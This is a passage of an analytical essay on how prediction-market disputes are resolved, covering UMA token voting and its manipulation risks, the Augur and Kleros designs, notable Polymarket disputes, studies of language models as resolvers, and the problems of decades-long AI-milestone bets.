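In August 2025, UMA's token holders approved a whitelist that limits who can propose answers but does not change who can vote. Polymarket Guide's *The Proposer Whitelist* reports that the first 40 accounts on it had made 96% of recent proposals and had been right 99.7% of the time, compared with 85.8% for everyone else. The other 4% of proposals therefore contained about two thirds of the errors. UMA's *Managed Proposers Update* (2025) reports that incorrect proposals fell by 59% and disputes by 68% in the first month. These are UMA's own figures, but they suggest that many disputes had come from careless or hasty proposals.

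### Why voters try to guess the majority

Voters on the losing side pay a penalty. When the present voting system began in 2023, voters lost 0.1% of their stake for each vote they missed or cast for a losing answer, according to UMA's *DVM 2.0*. The lost tokens go to voters on the winning side.

This rule rewards people for guessing how others will vote. Suppose a voter is 90% sure that the right answer is Yes, but thinks No has a 70% chance of winning. Voting Yes carries a 70% risk of a penalty and voting No only a 30% risk, so a voter who cares only about tokens will choose No. If enough people reason this way, No can win even though most of them believe the answer is Yes. DeFi Rate's *Polymarket Trader Loses $500K After Rules Change on Microstrategy BTC Market* similarly criticizes the design for rewarding, in practice, those who follow the largest bloc.

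UMA's defenders reply that the truth is the easiest answer for strangers to agree on. They draw on the economist Thomas Schelling, who noticed that people who can't communicate often coordinate by choosing whatever stands out. Two people meeting in New York without arranging a place might both go to Grand Central Station. Similarly, somebody who wants to agree with strangers about who won an election will probably name the real winner. UMA's *DVM 2.0 FAQ* therefore treats the most likely consensus among people who aren't colluding as the truth. UMA's *The Power of Blind Consensus* adds that sealed votes force each person to rely on their own judgement.

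This argument is convincing for bets on elections and football scores. It is less convincing for the bets that reach a vote, since people have already disputed two proposed answers to each. Sealing the votes also doesn't hide the discussion on Discord beforehand. Some traders watch UMA.rocks, a service that votes on behalf of many token holders, because they think it shows how the rest will vote.

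Token voting would be even less suitable for a probability verdict. If the evidence available in 2026 justified a 10% chance of some AI milestone, nothing would make 10% stand out from 8% or 12%. Voters might find it easiest to agree on 50%, or on the market price at the time.

### What it would cost to corrupt a vote

According to UMA's older documentation, the system is secure only if buying 51% of the tokens costs more than anyone could earn by corrupting it. If the tokens became too cheap, UMA could raise their price by charging fees to the contracts that rely on it and using the money to buy tokens.

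The Defiant's *Polymarket Controversy Heats Up After the Zelenskyy Suit Market Resolves* reports that all UMA tokens together were worth $95 million, while a single bet had $242 million in trading volume. At that price, 51% of the tokens would have cost about $48 million. Comparing token value with trading volume is somewhat misleading, because volume counts the same share each time it is sold, while an attacker's profit depends on how many shares they hold at the end. An attacker who bought 20 million shares in a false answer at 5 cents each would spend $1 million and receive $20 million, a profit of $19 million. Since the tokens would cost about $48 million, the attack would seem to cost more than it earned.

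But the attacker could sell the tokens afterwards. If the tokens cost V and lose a fraction d of their value before the sale, an attack that gains G is profitable when

G > dV

ignoring the small voting penalty. With G at $19 million and V at $48 million, the attack pays if the tokens lose less than about 39% of their value. The loss could easily be larger, because buying half of all tokens would push the price up and selling them would push it down. On the other hand, the attacker could use the same tokens to corrupt several bets at once.

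People who already own many tokens need to buy fewer to swing a vote. The Defiant's figures imply that the ten largest voters held about 30% of the tokens in an average vote. An answer needs more than 65% to win, so they would have needed allies with about another 35% to impose one, but only about another 5% to stop any answer from winning.

A briber might not need any tokens. In 2015 Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, described a scheme in which the briber promises voters that if they vote for the false answer and it loses, they will receive slightly more than the winning voters get. Voting for the false answer then pays better whichever side wins. If everyone does so, the false answer wins and the briber owes nothing. But the briber needs enough money to make the promise credible, and voters who want their tokens to keep their value may refuse.

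### How Augur and Kleros differ

Augur, a prediction market that opened in 2018, lets people challenge an answer by staking tokens on a different one. Each round of a dispute requires a larger stake. If the stake in a round reaches 2.5% of all tokens, the whole system splits into a separate version for each possible answer. Each token holder must then choose a version and can't switch later.

A dishonest majority can then impose a false answer only on its own version. If traders prefer the honest version, tokens on the other one lose nearly all their value, so d is close to 1 and an attack is much more expensive. The threat of a split deters attacks best when the truth is clear. In a dispute over what counts as AGI, both versions might keep supporters. A split also disrupts unrelated bets. Holders have only about two months to choose a version, which is a problem for anyone who made a 30-year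 bet and stopped following it.

Kleros, an online arbitration service, picks jurors at random from people who have staked its tokens, and a larger stake improves the chance of being picked. A first jury often has three members. The loser can pay to appeal to a jury with twice as many members plus one. As in UMA, jurors in the minority lose tokens to those in the majority.

Suppose a dishonest group owns 30% of the staked tokens. Its chance of getting a majority is 22% on a jury of three, 13% on a jury of seven and 5% on a jury of fifteen. Appeals to larger juries therefore protect honest users against a dishonest minority. But if the group owned 60% of the tokens, its chance would rise from 65% on a jury of three to 79% on a jury of fifteen.

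### Who casts the votes

The Wall Street Journal compared a year of UMA votes with Polymarket accounts. According to Mint, at least 60% of active voters had links to Polymarket accounts, and at least one voter had money on the outcome in more than 300 disputes, nearly one in five. In most disputes, the ten largest wallets (accounts that hold tokens) cast more than half of the votes.

Bloomberg found a similar concentration, with nine wallets casting roughly half of all votes on Polymarket disputes over three years, according to Outlook Money's *How Nine Crypto Wallets Influence Billion Dollar Polymarket Disputes*. The article also reports that 230 contracts went through the dispute process in April 2026, up from 79 six months earlier.

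These figures show that large holders have the opportunity to abuse the system, but not how often they have changed a result. One person can own several wallets, and one wallet can hold tokens for many people. A voter with money on the outcome may have had too few tokens to change the result. However, the journalists could only find conflicts of interest when they could link an account to a voter, so conflicts may be more common than they found.

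A spokesman for the foundation that oversees UMA said it had never seen credible evidence of manipulation and that complaints came from a few traders who had lost money. Polymarket says only 0.2% of its contracts lead to a vote. That is a good record for ordinary bets, but an AI forecast that needs a panel is likely to be one of the hard cases.

UMA lets people vote on their own bets, unlike a panel with recusal rules. In April 2026, UMA.rocks fired a member of its voting committee, known online as Scout, over allegations of past market manipulation. Scout denied manipulating markets but admitted that he routinely bet on disputes while helping to resolve them. He argued that voters without money at stake spent "five minutes max" on research. Having money at stake may make people read more, but it also gives them a reason to vote for the answer they have bet on. A panel can instead pay its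 members for their time.

The penalty for voting for the losing answer is probably too small to stop voters from backing a false answer that would profit them. Suppose a voter has staked $1 million in tokens and will gain $200,000 if a false answer wins. If there is a 2% chance that this voter's tokens will decide the result, voting for the false answer is worth $4,000 on average. If the true answer has an 80% chance of winning, voting against it adds only about $600 to the expected penalty.

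### Disputes over a suit and a bitcoin sale

In 2025, people bet on whether Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, would wear a suit in public between 22 May and 30 June. He attended a NATO summit in a dark jacket, shirt and trousers. Some traders called this a suit, while others pointed out that he wore no tie and the pieces did not match. Wen, Zhou and Huang (2026) report in *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?* that people proposed and disputed both answers before UMA token holders voted No. Angry traders complained of centralized power and subjective judgement, and UMA's co-founder Hart Lambur denied any manipulation.

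A panel of named members might also have split over the suit, but it could have published its reasons and its members' interests. Traders could then have seen whether the result came from the wording of the bet or from a member's own bet.

The next major dispute was over timing. Polymarket had a bet on whether Strategy, a company with very large bitcoin holdings, would sell any bitcoin by 31 May 2026. Crypto Valley Journal's *Polymarket UMA dispute over Strategy's Bitcoin sale puts UMA to the test* (2026) reports that Strategy sold 32 bitcoins, worth about $2.5 million, between 26 and 31 May, but disclosed the sale on 1 June. Polymarket then issued a clarification saying that nothing had confirmed the sale within the period of the bet. Voters could choose No if they thought the sale had to be announced by the deadline, Yes if they thought it only had to happen by then, or "too early" if they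 thought the rules were too vague. Yes shares fell below one cent after the dispute went to a vote, and DeFi Rate reports that one trader lost $500,000.

Under Polymarket's rules, clarifications cannot change the fundamental intent of a question. Yes seems the better answer to this question as worded, because the company did sell bitcoin by the deadline. A panel can avoid this problem if its instructions allow late evidence until a fixed date, as suggested earlier for AI milestones.

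Other disputes have been about single words. In June 2026, a $345 million market stalled over whether an interim agreement with Iran counted as the "permanent" peace the market required (Dina, 2026, *Polymarket's $345 million Iran peace bet is stuck because nobody can agree*).

No token vote on an AI milestone seems to be well documented yet. UMA's *Improving Oracle Efficiency with Managed Proposers* (2025) gives "Which company has the best AI model by the end of August?" as an example of a complex question. That question would be fairly easy to settle if it named a public leaderboard. A bet on whether AGI had arrived would be more like the bet on the suit, because voters would first have to decide what "AGI" meant.

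### Changes since the summer of 2026

Polymarket has come under more pressure to change the process. *Prediction markets are unreliable truth machines* (Vigna, 2026) reports that a lawsuit in July alleged that it was open to manipulation. In October, *Polymarket rolls out V2 upgrade with single ERC-1155 positions contract, pUSD collateral* (The Block, 2026) reported that the company was testing a rebuilt system that could take answers from UMA, the data provider Chainlink or other sources. It planned to use the system for new bets from 2 November. Chainlink works well for bets on whether a price will rise or fall, because a formula can settle them, but it can't settle questions of interpretation, such as what counts as a suit.

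The software that connects UMA to the new system still sends disputes to a token vote. OpenZeppelin's *UMA OOReporter Audit* (2026) shows that the process also depends on trusted people. UMA's operators choose the bond and the length of the challenge period, and an authorised person has to finalise each result. If a bet gets stuck, a Polymarket administrator may be able to settle it. The software sets no limit on how long a bet can remain unresolved.

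Polymarket has overruled UMA on rare occasions, and UMA has an emergency procedure that lets administrators bypass the vote. Both systems therefore give some people some of a judge's powers, but without the published charter and named members that a panel would have.

*ETH-Staked Oracle for Prediction Markets* proposes reducing the power of large holders by giving each wallet votes equal to the square root of its stake, so a wallet with 100 coins gets 10 votes instead of 100. But an owner who split the coins evenly among 100 wallets would have 100 votes again. The rule works only if the system can identify which wallets belong to the same person, and UMA's voters are mostly anonymous.

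### Language models as resolvers

Wen and colleagues tested whether language models could replace the token vote. They gave five models 259 disputed Polymarket bets and told them to search only for information from before the final decision. Each model answered three times, and the researchers used its majority answer. DeepSeek V3.1 matched the final result on 232 bets (89.6%), while the worst model, a search version of GPT-4o, matched 71.4%.

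A model that matched every UMA result would repeat UMA's mistakes, so agreement with UMA doesn't prove that a model is right. The sample also included bets disputed only once, some of which probably never reached a vote and may have been fairly easy. The models may have found later information despite their instructions, as often happens with searches limited by date.

The models were poor at predicting from a bet's rules whether people would dispute it. On 1,098 bets, half of them disputed, the best model was right 57% of the time and the worst 40%. Wen and colleagues conclude that disputes depend mainly on later events and conflicting reports. If so, careful wording alone won't prevent them. But the models may have missed weaknesses in the rules that a human expert would notice.

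Kota (2026), in *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution*, used 1,189 questions from Kalshi, whose staff resolve its bets. These were ordinary questions, not a selection of disputed ones. Three models received the same evidence and answered separately:

| Method | Correct |
|---|---|
| Always answer No | 59.0% |
| Best single model | 82.4% |
| Vote weighted by the models' confidence | 83.4% |
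| Answer after the models debated | About 76% |

Voting helped only slightly because the models tended to make the same mistakes. Debate made the results worse because confident models with wrong answers persuaded others to abandon right ones. When all three models agreed with high confidence, they were right 97.9% of the time, but they did so on only 47% of the questions. The weighted vote was right on only about 71% of the rest.

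Kota suggests letting models settle the unanimous cases and sending the rest to people. That seems sensible for short-range questions, but only ten of the 1,189 were about science and technology, so the 97.9% may not apply to AI milestones. Both studies also used models from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

### Bets that last for decades

Most bets on Polymarket are short-term, but an AI forecast may not come due for decades. Bettors' money would be locked up until then, which can keep the price from reflecting the true probability.

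Suppose a Yes share in an event due by 2056 sells for 10 cents, although well-informed traders put the chance at 2%. A No share would cost them 90 cents and pay an expected 98 cents in 30 years, a return of about 0.3% a year. A trader who could earn 4% elsewhere would pay only about 30 cents for the No share, so nobody has much reason to correct the price. Paying interest on the locked money would help, but traders would have to trust whoever held it until 2056.

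The token must also remain valuable. If the total value of UMA's tokens fell by 90% from $95 million, 51% of them would cost less than $5 million, and an attack on a large old bet could easily be profitable. The token's price may depend on whether Polymarket continues to use UMA, since the new system can take answers from other sources. Polymarket's future is uncertain too. CryptoPotato's *Polymarket Lays Off Employees and Ends Contractor Deals* (2026) reports that trading on its international platform fell by 36% in the third quarter of 2026, while its US platform grew rapidly and narrowly overtook it.

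Polymarket has changed how it resolves disputes several times in about five years, so someone who bets there in 2026 on an event in 2056 can't know who will decide the result or how. The organisers of such a bet could name a person or institution to take over if the token became worthless or the platform closed, but that would mean appointing a judge after all.
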